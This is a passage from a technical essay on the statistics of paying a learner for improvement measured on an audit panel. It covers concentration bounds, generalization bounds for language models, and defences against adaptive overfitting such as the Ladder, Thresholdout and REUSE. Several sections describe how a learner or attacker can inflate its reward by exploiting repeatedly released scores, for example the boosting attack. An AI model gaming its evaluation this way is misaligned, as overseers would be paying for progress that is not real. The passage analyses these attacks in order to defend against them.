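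The budget is also proportional to the range R. Without a floor on the predicted probabilities, log-loss has no upper limit and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. A floor of 0.01 is too high for a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), since a uniform guess gives each token a probability of only 0.00002. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) instead mix the model's predictions with a small share α of the uniform distribution. With α = 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, the loss is at most about 13.1 nats, and a given budget needs about eight times as many cases as with R = 4.605. They also treat a whole document as one case, because the tokens within a document depend on each other. A payer who counted tokens as independent cases would get a budget that is far too small.

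### Fixing the starting model first

The payer usually knows the starting model before drawing the panel. Its error then needs no union bound, and only overstating its loss can inflate the reward. For the final model, only understating matters. Splitting δ equally between these two risks gives a budget of:

R · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + R · √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

Here N counts only the models where the run might end. With 1,000 such models and 512 cases, the budget falls from 0.94 nats to 0.28 + 0.47 = 0.75. With a million models, it falls from 1.20 to 0.88. The fraction saved approaches one half as N grows.

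*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives the same one-sided bound for any model fixed independently of the test sample. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights in the model. If the final model is also fixed before the test sample is drawn, both terms are small for this reason, and a paired test that compares the two models case by case can give an even tighter bound.

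### Classes with infinitely many models

A model with real-valued parameters belongs to an infinite class, so ln N is infinite. Three standard tools replace N with a finite quantity, and any bound they give on Δ can be used in the same 2Δ theorem.

A covering number is the smallest number of models needed to represent the whole class to within a tolerance ε. Every model in the class has a neighbour in this finite set whose loss differs by at most ε on every test case. Moving from a model to its neighbour changes the panel loss and the true audit loss by at most ε each, so Δ for the whole class is at most Δ for the finite set plus 2ε. If a class has 10 parameters and a grid of 100 values for each achieves ε = 0.01 nats, the set contains 100¹⁰ models, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 46. With 50,000 cases, the budget is 0.21 nats for the set plus 0.04 for the tolerance. The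 logarithm grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the budget would be far larger for a model with a billion parameters.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit noise. Each panel case gets a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. The best-fitting model is the one that maximizes (1/n) · [σ₁·ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + σₙ·ℓ(θ, zₙ)], which is largest when losses are high where the sign is +1 and low where it is −1. The complexity is the average of this maximum. With probability at least 1 − δ, Δ is at most twice the complexity plus R · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). If the class can produce any pattern of losses on the panel, the best model has loss R on the cases with sign +1 and 0 on the rest. Half the signs are +1 on average, so the complexity is R/2, and the bound on Δ exceeds R, the largest possible error.

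PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let some models have a smaller error allowance than others. Before drawing the panel, the payer gives each model h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. In the simplest version, which Lotfi and colleagues use, model h gets the share δ·P(h) of the failure probability, and ln(1/P(h)) takes the place of ln N:

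E(h) ≤ Ê(h) + R · √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A common choice of P gives more weight to models with short compressed descriptions. A description of k bits then contributes about 0.69·k to the numerator. Because the allowance differs between models, the budget is the starting model's allowance plus the final model's. Full PAC-Bayes theorems also cover a model drawn at random from a learned distribution, with a KL divergence in place of ln(1/P(h)).

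All three tools require the payer to know the class, which is difficult when a learner can rewrite itself. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so improves its own measure of success. Each class it passes through is small enough to learn from a finite sample, but without a cap on the degree, their union may not be. They prove that guarantees of learning from finite data, whatever the distribution, survive self-modification exactly when the union of all the classes the agent could reach has bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. If the learner is free to enlarge its architecture, a Δ computed for the current one therefore covers too small a class.

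### Why counting weights fails for neural networks

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a neural network's class is finite and its size can be counted. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 million. With 512 cases and R = 4.605, the formula gives Δ = 479 nats. The loss can't exceed 4.605, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing. A million weights is tiny by current standards, yet even a network of that size would need about 47 billion cases to reduce the budget to 0.1 nats.

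Counting prompts has the same problem. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that a vocabulary of size V allows V^L prompts of length L, enough to make bounds of this type vacuous on small samples. For prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln N is 1,082, and with 512 cases Δ is 4.74 nats, just above R. At 20 tokens, the budget 2Δ is still 4.27 nats. The paper instead uses a PAC-Bayes prior that makes better use of what is known about good prompts.

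For some years it was unclear whether better counting methods could produce useful bounds for neural networks. Learning theorists use the term uniform convergence for bounding Δ over a whole class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several published bounds increased with the size of the training set. On images of handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68.

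They then constructed cases in which every such bound must fail. In one, each input has a few informative coordinates and many noisy ones. A linear classifier trained on this data learns the informative part, along with a trace of the noise in each training example. The trace is harmless on new data, and test error is tiny. But if someone reverses the noise in every training example and leaves the rest alone, the classifier gets all of them wrong. The reversed dataset is just as likely to occur as the original, so a bound that holds for all the trained classifiers on nearly all datasets must allow for a classifier paired with its reversed dataset. Even when the class contains only classifiers that training would produce, all with test error below ε, the error allowance is at least 1 − ε. A two-layer neural network trained on points from two nested spheres behaved the same way.

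Nagarajan and Kolter proved the result only for particular tasks, and they acknowledge that explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, might avoid the problem. More importantly for an audit, their panel was the training set. If the panel is separate and the learner gets no information about it until training ends, the sequence of models doesn't depend on the panel, so the payer can treat the sequence as a list written in advance. A run of 5,000 steps then produces 5,001 models, so N = 5,001 however large the network is. The budget is about 1.0 nats with 512 cases and 0.10 nats with 50,000. If the panel's scores influence training, as they do through Mittal and Gupta's scheduler, N must also include the models that other scores would have led to.

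### Bounds for language models in 2025 and 2026

Nagarajan and Kolter speculated that compression might help by removing the noisy component from a network, and most later progress has come from compression. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, covering models with up to about 800 million parameters. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that these bounds required compressing the models by a factor of more than 100, which crippled them.

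In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) eased the problem by using individual tokens as data, with a method that allows each token to depend on those before it. Because a training set has far more tokens than documents, they needed much less compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds, even for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

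A "non-vacuous" guarantee, though, usually only has to beat random guessing. In a typical calculation by Finzi and colleagues, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, the bound allows the true loss to be about 1.8 nats higher, and random guessing gives a loss of about 11. A margin of 1.8 nats is too wide for comparing two good models, since neither could improve by much more than that in total. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of active features inside a model instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.37 bits and the bound was 14.84, against 15.62 for guessing. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 and became vacuous.

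Fine-tuning is more promising, because the description only has to cover the change to a model that already existed. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a teacher with many adjustable weights, then trained a student with very few to imitate it. The bound depends only on the final model's score and the length of its description, so the teacher's size does not loosen it. The students' changes took up nearly 15,000 times less space than the teachers', and the students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

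It also exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9–51%, which comes close to the decision rule above in that the gain remains after subtracting an allowance for error. The guarantee required between 440,000 and 2.5 million training prompts. Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that such small changes are enough for much larger models.

Lamb and colleagues computed error bounds for safety judges, models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They used five judges of up to 8 billion parameters and four datasets. With LoRA, the usual method of fine-tuning through small added matrices, the bounds were vacuous in every case, even with 300,000 examples. Describing the LoRA changes took at least 0.8 million bits on that dataset. By the simple formula above, this alone would add 0.96 to an error rate. Their more compact method needs as few as 80 bits for an 8-billion-parameter judge.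 On the largest dataset, one judge fine-tuned this way had an error bound of 22.6% and a test error of 21.3%. On the smallest, with 792 examples, the figures were 39.4% and 20.4%.

These bounds reuse the training data as the panel, which saves scarce examples but makes Δ hard to control. Lamb and colleagues also computed an ordinary bound on examples held back from training. This bound became tighter than the first kind when around 10% of the data was held back on the two smallest datasets and 1% on another. On the largest dataset, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other. A separate panel is therefore usually the simpler and stronger choice for an audit with a few thousand cases to spare.

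### How large the error was in practice

Mittal and Gupta measured Δ directly. For each predictor in finite families, they compared the loss on panels of various sizes with the loss on a larger set of fresh cases. Over 20 seeds, the largest gap shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the n^−0.5 in the formula. Quadrupling the panel therefore cut the gap to about 48% of its former size, compared with the 50% the formula predicts.

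The rate matched well, but the gaps were smaller than the formula allows, and Mittal and Gupta call the Hoeffding constant loose. Hoeffding's inequality must hold even in the worst case, where half of the losses are 0 and half are R. With R = 4.605, the standard deviation in that case is 2.3 nats. If a model's losses have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats, its typical panel error is about a third of the worst-case value. The union bound loosens the result further because it assumes that no two models err on the same panel, although similar models tend to do so.

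Mittal and Gupta conclude that one can measure the budget empirically, which is true for a known, finite family. Relying on measurement is riskier when a learner optimises its reward, because the largest gap among sampled models can be much smaller than the largest gap in the reachable class, and an optimiser searches for the models that the panel scores too highly. A measured Δ is useful for checking how loose the formula is, but it can't replace the formula as a guarantee.

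Their memorisation test, which trained a model directly on a panel of 24 cases, shows how large the gap can become. The panel loss fell by 2.39 nats while the loss on fresh cases rose by 1.50. The reward therefore exceeded true progress by 3.88 nats (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding), with a standard deviation of 0.20 across seeds.

The theorem still holds here, but only because Δ was at least 1.94 nats for the models involved. A payer who wrongly treated the first and last models as a pair fixed in advance would use N = 2. With n = 24, the formula would then give a budget of 2.78 nats, and from the reward of 2.39 the payer would conclude that the model had become at most 0.39 nats worse, when it had actually become 1.50 nats worse.

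### What the Lean proof checks

The Lean version of the theorem assumes that panel and true losses differ by at most Δ for every model in a given class. It proves that, for any sequence of models from that class, the total panel reward is at most the total true reward plus 2Δ. The code first proves the telescoping sum by induction on the number of steps. The main proof then rewrites both totals as differences between endpoints, applies the assumption to the first and last models, and finishes with simple arithmetic. The code also proves the entropy floor that limits the reward available from noise, including the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

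The code defines the expression R · √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) but omits the concentration step, the proof that a random panel is likely to stay within that bound. The Hoeffding and union-bound argument above supplies this step. No proof assistant can check whether the payer drew the cases independently, kept them away from the learner, and counted every model the learner could have reached.

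## Reusing the same panel many times

Rewarding a learner after every step means scoring thousands of models on the same panel. Mittal and Gupta call their bound "horizon-free" because the budget, 2Δ, doesn't depend on the number of steps. That is correct only if Δ covers every model the learner could reach. Even if the audit is sealed, the learner gets information about the panel from each score, and by acting on it can reach models that nobody could have listed in advance. A longer run can therefore require a larger Δ, and so a larger budget.

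### When adaptivity costs nothing

With 1,000 models listed in advance and a panel of 512 cases, the budget is 0.94 nats at 95% confidence. It depends only on the list and the panel, so it still holds if the learner later sees every score, switches between models a million times, or reads the panel. The payer needs no union bound over time as long as the learner stays on the list.

Most learners build the next model partly from the last score instead of choosing from a list. Testing such models on the same panel is adaptive reuse. Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that doesn't depend on the panel, so it doesn't apply to one built from panel scores.

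The payer can still get a valid bound by counting every model that any sequence of scores could have produced. Suppose the learner's method and its random numbers are settled before the payer draws the panel. The starting model is then known. If a score can take 2^b different values (b bits), there are 2^b possible second models, one for each value. Each of these leads to 2^b possible third models, and so on. After Q scores there are 2^(bQ) possible models, and adding all the earlier ones at most doubles the count:

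ln N ≤ (bQ + 1) · ln 2

The panel determines which path the learner takes through this tree, but the tree doesn't depend on the panel. Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds for each model in the tree, and the union bound extends it to all of them simultaneously.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues prove a general version in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Suppose that a bad outcome has probability at most β for any fixed feedback. If the learner instead receives k bits of feedback that depend on the data, the probability is at most 2^k · β. The payer needs to know how many bits the learner received, but not how the learner works.

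The following budgets are for a panel of 50,000 cases, with R = 4.605 nats and δ = 0.05 as before. A 10-bit score has about 1,000 possible values.

| Scores released (Q) | Models fixed in advance | 1 bit per score | 10 bits per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 2.43 |
| 8,000 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 6.86 |

With feedback, ln N grows in proportion to Q, the number of scores, so the budget grows with the square root of Q. Reducing the budget to 0.1 nats for 8,000 one-bit answers would take about 23.5 million cases.

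Sometimes the learner has fewer possible choices than there are possible scores, and the payer can count the choices instead. In Mittal and Gupta's training experiments, the scheduler chose one of 32 puzzle families at each of 5,000 steps. If scores affect the model only through these choices, there are at most 32⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so ln N is at most about 17,300, however precise the scores are. Even with the 12,288 pooled cases from the learnable families, the budget would be a vacuous 7.7 nats. Although the finite-class formula can't show it, the real excess is probably far smaller, because a scheduler that only decides what to practise has little opportunity to fit the answers to particular cases.

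### How small bits of luck add up

In the earlier example, 1,000 models guess at random on 100 true-or-false questions, and the luckiest gets around 66 right. If someone builds one more model that answers each question by a majority vote among the models that scored above 50, it will get around 96 right, although its true score is still 50%.

The models that scored above 50 agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, by about four questions on average. A single model's answer to any one question is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, but the vote combines hundreds of these small advantages while the models' random disagreements largely cancel out. The models have no advantage on new questions, so voting does not improve accuracy there.

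Only the last model in this example, the vote, depends on earlier scores. If all 1,001 models had been fixed in advance, the formula would bound the error at 23 points with δ = 0.05, but the vote's error is about 46 points. The vote uses one bit from each earlier score, so it could have been any of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ models, and counting all of them makes the bound vacuous.

In general, if k models guess on n questions, the vote's expected score on the panel is roughly Φ(√(k/(πn))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The excess therefore grows like √(k/n) while it is small, whereas the excess from picking the single best guesser grows only like √(ln k/n).

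Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this the boosting attack and prove that its excess is at least proportional to √(k/n). They tested it against the rule used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, of releasing scores rounded to 0.00001. The test used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the published score. That score improved rapidly with the number of submissions, while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance.

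This can happen without anyone attacking the panel. In a simulation by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases (the panel), each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to its label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Models are often built this way, and checking the correlations on held-out data looks like good practice. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout cases, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

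### The scalar-feedback experiment

Mittal and Gupta tested an attacker that saw only the released scores and used them to propose new models. It made 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 cases, and they repeated the experiment with 20 seeds. They measured the gap between reward on the reused panel and reward on fresh cases, and counted a win for the attacker when this gap exceeded 1.64 nats.

| Release rule | Gap (nats) | Attacker's wins |
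|---|---|---|
| Exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Fresh subsample for each score | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The threshold is what the formula for a fixed list gives with one model per query. With N = 8,000, δ = 0.05, n = 200 and R = 4.605:

2Δ = 2 × 4.605 × √(ln(320,000)/400) = 1.64

The gap of 3.24 does not violate the theorem, because the 8,000 models were not fixed in advance. Even with one bit per score, the tree of possible models gives Δ = 17 nats, far above the largest possible error of 4.605, so the formula gives no useful bound for this learner and panel. The experiment does refute the shortcut of setting N to the number of queries.

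For the same reason, a gap below 1.64 doesn't show that a release rule has restored the guarantee. The gap under subsampling is 1.37, which is still almost twice the true progress Mittal and Gupta measured in another experiment (at most 0.74 nats). A reward that could be off by 1.37 would be of little use to a payer.

The attacker beat the threshold in all 20 seeds with panels of up to 800 cases, and in none with panels of 3,200 or more. Mittal and Gupta also report that the attack stayed below the threshold at the scale of their actual training panels. They attribute the change to the panel's capacity exceeding the query budget, but 3,200 cases is well below the budget of 8,000 queries, so the results don't support a simple comparison of cases with queries. The panel size at which an attack fails depends on how good the attack is. By the formula above, a vote based on 8,000 random guessers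 would score about 81% on 3,200 true-or-false questions, against a true 50%. That gap of about 31 points far exceeds the 4.5-point error the fixed-list formula allows, so 3,200 cases is not a safe panel size in general.

### Single use, rounding and subsampling

The gaps of 0.00 probably mean that the attacker learned nothing, not that the panel measured real learning perfectly. If the attacker had moved to a different model, sampling error alone would usually have produced some gap. The experiment didn't run an honest learner under each release rule, so it can't show how much useful feedback the defences leave.

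A payer who releases a single score at the end of a run has the strongest guarantee. The panel can't have influenced the starting model or the final one, so with 512 cases and δ = 0.05 the budget is 0.55 nats, however many steps the run took. But the learner gets no guidance from the panel.

Rounding hides small changes in the panel loss from the learner but still shows large ones. A change that affects one of the 200 cases moves the panel loss by at most 4.605/200, or 0.023 nats. If the score is rounded to the nearest 0.5, an attacker that makes small changes usually gets no feedback. An honest learner that gains 0.03 nats per step would also see the score move only about once in 17 steps.

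Rounding gives only a weak guarantee, however. A score rounded to the nearest 0.5 still has ten possible values, or 3.3 bits, and the budget grows with every release. A more careful attacker could also adjust its model until the score is just beside a rounding boundary, where changing one case changes the rounded score. Blum and Hardt prove that their boosting attack works with any rounding step up to 1/√n on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.07 for 200 cases, so rounding to the third or fourth decimal place offers almost no protection.

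Subsampling adds noise to the score, but the attacker can average out the noise by scoring the same model repeatedly or by combining the scores of many similar models. If each subsample comes from the same 200 cases, as the remaining gap suggests, this average approaches the ordinary panel loss. The noise slows both the attacker and an honest learner.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where participants mainly need to know the best score so far. It keeps a record of the lowest loss it has released and handles each new model as follows:

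1. Compute the model's panel loss.
2. If this is below the record by more than a margin η, release the loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and make it the new record.
3. Otherwise, release the old record again.

This resembles rewarding a learner only when it reaches a new low, but with a margin η added. The margin limits how much the learner can discover, because on a scale from 0 to 1 the record can fall only about 1/η times. A list of the steps at which the record fell, with the new values, describes everything the learner has heard after t models. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most (1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits.

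With η = 0.05 and 8,000 models, this comes to 424 bits, compared with 8,000 at one bit per model. If the panel has 50,000 cases, then with 95% probability every model in the tree has a panel error of at most 0.055. A payer who rewards the fall from the first released score to the last has a budget of twice that error plus η for rounding, or about 0.16. Releasing exact 10-bit scores from the same panel would make the budget vacuous.

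The payer must choose η before the run. A smaller η gives more feedback but makes the tree larger. With the best η, Blum and Hardt's bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a fixed list. They also prove that no method can get the error below about √(ln k/n) for k models, even if the models are fixed in advance. Whether the gap between these two rates could be closed was an open problem when they wrote.

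A version without η requires the new loss to beat the record by at least one standard error of the difference between the two models' losses. This test is heuristic because it assumes that the models don't depend on the panel and doesn't correct for repeated testing. Still, it kept the error small under the boosting attack. Each new record is harder to beat by luck, so k random models produce only about ln k records.

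Blum and Hardt also applied this version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Only a few of the top ten places changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so this is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but not that it was needed there.

The Ladder releases a new score only when a model sets a record. With η = 0.05, a learner that gains 0.01 per step on a 0-to-1 scale gets a new score only every five or six steps. Between scores, it has to use its own training data to tell good changes from bad ones. The payer should also keep the model that set the record, since the released score describes that model and a later one may be worse.

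Running several copies of the learner weakens the protection if each copy has its own Ladder and the copies share the feedback they receive. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses the same problem for a participant with many accounts. With M accounts, the number of cases needed for a given error is proportional to M, up to logarithmic factors. A payer can avoid this by running one Ladder for all copies and counting all their models together.

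### The reusable holdout

The learner's training data can often answer a question about a model without using the panel. Dwork and colleagues use this in Thresholdout, which checks whether the training data and the panel agree. It works with any loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and starts with an allowance of B corrections. For each model it does the following:

1. Compute the average loss on the training set and on the panel.
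2. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, return the training average. The learner finds out only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, return the panel average with random noise added and use up one correction.
4. Once no corrections are left, stop answering.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that replacing any one panel case changes the probability of any answer only by a small factor. However the learner processes the answers, it can't find out much about particular cases, so it can't fit its models closely to those cases.

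Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the true loss. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n². If the payer rewards the fall in these answers, the budget is 2τ, because the total reward depends only on the answers for the first and last models, and each is off by at most τ.

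The constants in the proof are large, so for 8,000 queries, ten corrections, τ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 20 million cases. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. In their simulation, they used 10,000 cases and a threshold of 0.04, and changed the type of noise. The procedure no longer reported a false accuracy of 63%. When they gave 20 of the 10,000 attributes a weak real relationship with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

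Thresholdout suits a learner whose training loss is usually close to its loss on new cases. A large neural network can memorise its training set and have a much lower loss there than on the panel. Almost every query would then use up a correction, and the procedure would soon stop.

Their other method, SparseValidate, has better constants. It answers yes-or-no questions about the panel, such as "Is the panel loss more than 0.1 above the training loss?", and stops after B yeses. With m questions, there are at most m^B possible sequences of answers, because the positions of the yeses determine the whole sequence. For 8,000 questions and a limit of ten yeses, about 5,100 cases are enough to keep every model's panel error below 0.1. Without that limit, it would take 277,000. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, count histories in a similar way for a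 learner whose only feedback is which changes the evaluator accepted.

SparseValidate gives no loss figures, so a learner finds out that something is wrong but not how wrong it is. A payer can use it to warn about overfitting while the learner trains on other data, then measure the reward on a separate panel.

### Limits on the number of queries

Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no release rule run by a payer with limited computing power can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions in the worst case, if the learner may ask anything. Blum and Hardt cite proofs of this by Hardt and Ullman (2014) and by Steinke and Ullman (2015). The worst case is an adversarial learner that knows the true distribution and uses its questions to work out which cases are in the panel.

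For 200 cases, n² is 40,000, five times the 8,000 queries in Mittal and Gupta's experiment. Releasing 8,000 exact scores can still be unsafe, because exact scores can fail badly after about n queries. The n² result applies even to well-designed efficient rules, which must fail in the worst case beyond roughly that many queries. It describes how the limit grows with n and doesn't give a precise cutoff for a particular panel.

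The Ladder and Thresholdout avoid the limit by reporting less from the panel. The Ladder has to be accurate only about the best model so far, and Thresholdout has to take a figure from the panel only when the training data are misleading. Neither method gets around the limit for a payer who wants an accurate panel score for every model, in any order the learner chooses.

### Measuring how much the scores reveal

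Counting bits gives the most that each score could reveal about the panel, but a predictable score reveals little. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing the learner's final model would reduce uncertainty about the panel. It can't exceed the information in the released scores and is often much smaller.

Russo and Zou (2016) and Xu and Raginsky (2017) developed bounds based on this quantity. Let m be the amount by which the panel understates the final model's loss, averaged over possible panels. A standard inequality from information theory says that for any s > 0:

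s · m ≤ I + ln(expected value of exp(s × understatement) if model and panel were independent)

The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality limits the last term to s²R²/(8n). Dividing by s and choosing the best s gives:

m ≤ R · √(I/(2n))

If the payer fixed the starting model before drawing the panel, that model's average error is zero, so m is also the average reward excess. Suppose the payer answers 8,000 yes-or-no questions, each with a 1% chance of a yes regardless of earlier answers. Each answer carries about 0.08 bits, so I is at most 646 bits, or 448 nats. With 50,000 cases and R = 4.605, the average excess is at most 0.31 nats. If yes and no were equally likely, the bound would be 1.08 nats.

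This bound covers only the average. A release rule could reveal nothing on most panels and nearly everything on a few, and still have low mutual information. Dwork and colleagues calculate that if a failure has a one-in-a-million chance when model and panel are independent, one bit of mutual information can raise that chance to 2.5%.

A stricter measure, max-information, limits how much any possible output can change the probability of any possible panel. One bit of max-information can at most double the chance of failure, from one in a million to two in a million. Max-information also adds up over successive releases, so a payer can combine different rules and keep one running total. It is the better choice for a budget that must hold with a stated probability, while mutual information is useful for estimating the typical excess.

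### The cost of changing panels

Replacing the panel now and then seems to solve the problem, because everything the learner has discovered about the old panel becomes useless. But the rewards then telescope only within each panel. If θ_a is the model at the time of the first replacement and θ_b the model at the end of the second panel's use, the total is:

[Ê₁(θ₀) − Ê₁(θ_a)] + [Ê₂(θ_a) − Ê₂(θ_b)]

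The two losses for θ_a come from different panels, so they don't cancel. Each bracket can exceed the true improvement over its stretch by as much as 2Δ, so the worst-case budget for k panels is k · 2Δ.

If the payer splits a fixed number of cases into k panels, each panel is smaller, so Δ grows by a factor of √k. With 50,000 cases and a list of 1,000 models, one panel gives a budget of 0.09 nats. Ten panels of 5,000 cases give 0.30 nats each, for a total of 3.0, or 3.3 if the payer also divides δ so that all ten bounds hold at once.

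The actual excess will usually be smaller than this. At the start of each stretch, the new panel can't have influenced the current model, so its errors on that model are as likely to be negative as positive, and across stretches they partly cancel. But by the end of each stretch, the learner has had time to select for errors that inflate the reward, so the errors there tend to add up.

The trainer can prevent this accumulation by recomputing the total reward at every change of panel. They score the original model θ₀ and the current model θ_a on the new panel and adjust the total to Ê₂(θ₀) − Ê₂(θ_a). If the learner had exploited the old panel, it loses the surplus reward. The total then depends only on the newest panel, so the budget is 2Δ for that panel, however many came before. The trainer has to keep the original model and be willing to take back reward.

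Keeping one panel unused until the end is a simpler way to support a claim about the whole run. Of the 50,000 cases, the payer might use 40,000 for feedback and reserve 10,000. When training stops, the payer scores only the first and last models on the reserved cases. Neither model can depend on those cases, so the budget for that claim is 0.13 nats, even if the learner has completely overfitted the other panel. The rewards paid during training may still have been too high, unless the payer treated them as advances and made the final payment depend on the reserved panel. If the learner continues training after receiving the result, the payer will need another untouched panel for the next claim.

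## Accepting or rejecting each change

A reserved panel can support a claim about how much a system improved over a whole run. It doesn't show whether each change along the way was an improvement, and a good total can hide bad changes. Suppose a learner makes two changes, with these results in percent correct, so that higher is better:

| | Start | After change 1 | After change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
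| Panel accuracy | 70 | 71 | 75 |
| True accuracy | 70 | 69 | 75 |

The panel shows a rise of 5 points and the true rise is also 5, so the reward excess is zero, even though the first change made the system worse. The panel's error on the middle system cancels out of the total, so the reward excess doesn't reflect the harm from that change.

Accepting a change that doesn't improve true performance is a false promotion, even if the change does no harm. Someone who cares only about the final result may not mind a few false promotions. They matter more when each accepted system is used before the next one replaces it, or when people want to know which changes worked.

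In principle, the payer can apply the 2Δ budget to single changes by accepting only those that gain more than 2Δ on the panel. But for 1,600 systems fixed in advance and a panel of 2,000 cases, the finite-class formula gives a 2Δ of 10.5 points of accuracy at 95% confidence, and few single changes gain that much.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

A paired comparison tests both systems on the same panel, so errors that affect both alike largely cancel. For example, a panel with too many hard cases lowers both scores but hardly changes the difference between them. For each case, the payer records +1 if only the new system is right, −1 if only the current one is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is the measured gain, and its standard error is at most √(d/n), where d is the share of the n cases on which the systems disagree. If two systems are each right about 75% of the time and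 disagree on 10% of 2,000 cases, the standard error is 0.7 points. It would be 1.4 points if each system had its own panel of 2,000.

The sign test uses only the disagreements. Suppose the new system wins n₊ of M disagreements. If it is no better than the current system, its chance of winning each one is at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least n₊ heads in M fair coin flips. With 200 disagreements, a 113 to 87 win for the new system is a measured gain of 1.3 points and has a p-value just under 4%, so it would pass a single test at the 5% level.

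That calculation is valid for one candidate chosen without reference to the panel. Sun and colleagues list three ways an improvement loop invalidates it: the loop picks the best of several candidates in each round, repeats this over many rounds, and produces later candidates that depend on earlier results from the same cases. Standard corrections for multiple testing handle the selection and repetition but not the dependence.

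### Splitting the error over decision histories

Their method, REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), handles all three. In each round, a proposer (a language model or any other search method) suggests K candidates. The payer uses a sign test on the panel to compare each candidate with the current system. If any pass, the one with the largest measured gain becomes the current system. The proposer learns which candidate won, if any, but not their scores.

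The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

1. The panel is an independent sample from the audit distribution, unrelated to the starting system, the proposer's own data and its random numbers.
2. The panel influences the search only through the promotion decisions.

Together they give a tree of possible candidates like the one for released scores, but with a branch for each promotion decision. The tree doesn't depend on the panel, so the sign test is valid for every candidate in it.

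Suppose p promotions have occurred before round t. There are C(t−1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which they happened (the binomial coefficient) and K^p ways to choose the winners. REUSE gives each comparison in round t the error level

δ(t, p) = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1))

where w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). The extra factor of K covers the candidates now under test. Adding up the levels over all histories and candidates cancels the denominator and leaves α times the sum of the weights. Each set of weights adds up to at most 1 (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + …), however long the run lasts. With probability at least 1 − α, therefore, every promotion in the whole run is a true improvement. The proposer may even be trying to cheat, as long as the two assumptions hold.

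Sorting histories by their number of promotions is essential. With eight candidates a round, there are 9¹⁹⁹ possible histories before round 200, but only about 662 million of them contain exactly three promotions. An equal split over all 9¹⁹⁹ would leave each comparison a level below 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Even a candidate that won all of 200 disagreements would fail, because its p-value would be about 10⁻⁶⁰.

### How large a gain the test can detect

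REUSE spends half of δ(t, p) on the sign test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. For large panels, Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain the test reliably detects is about

√(2 · d · ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n)

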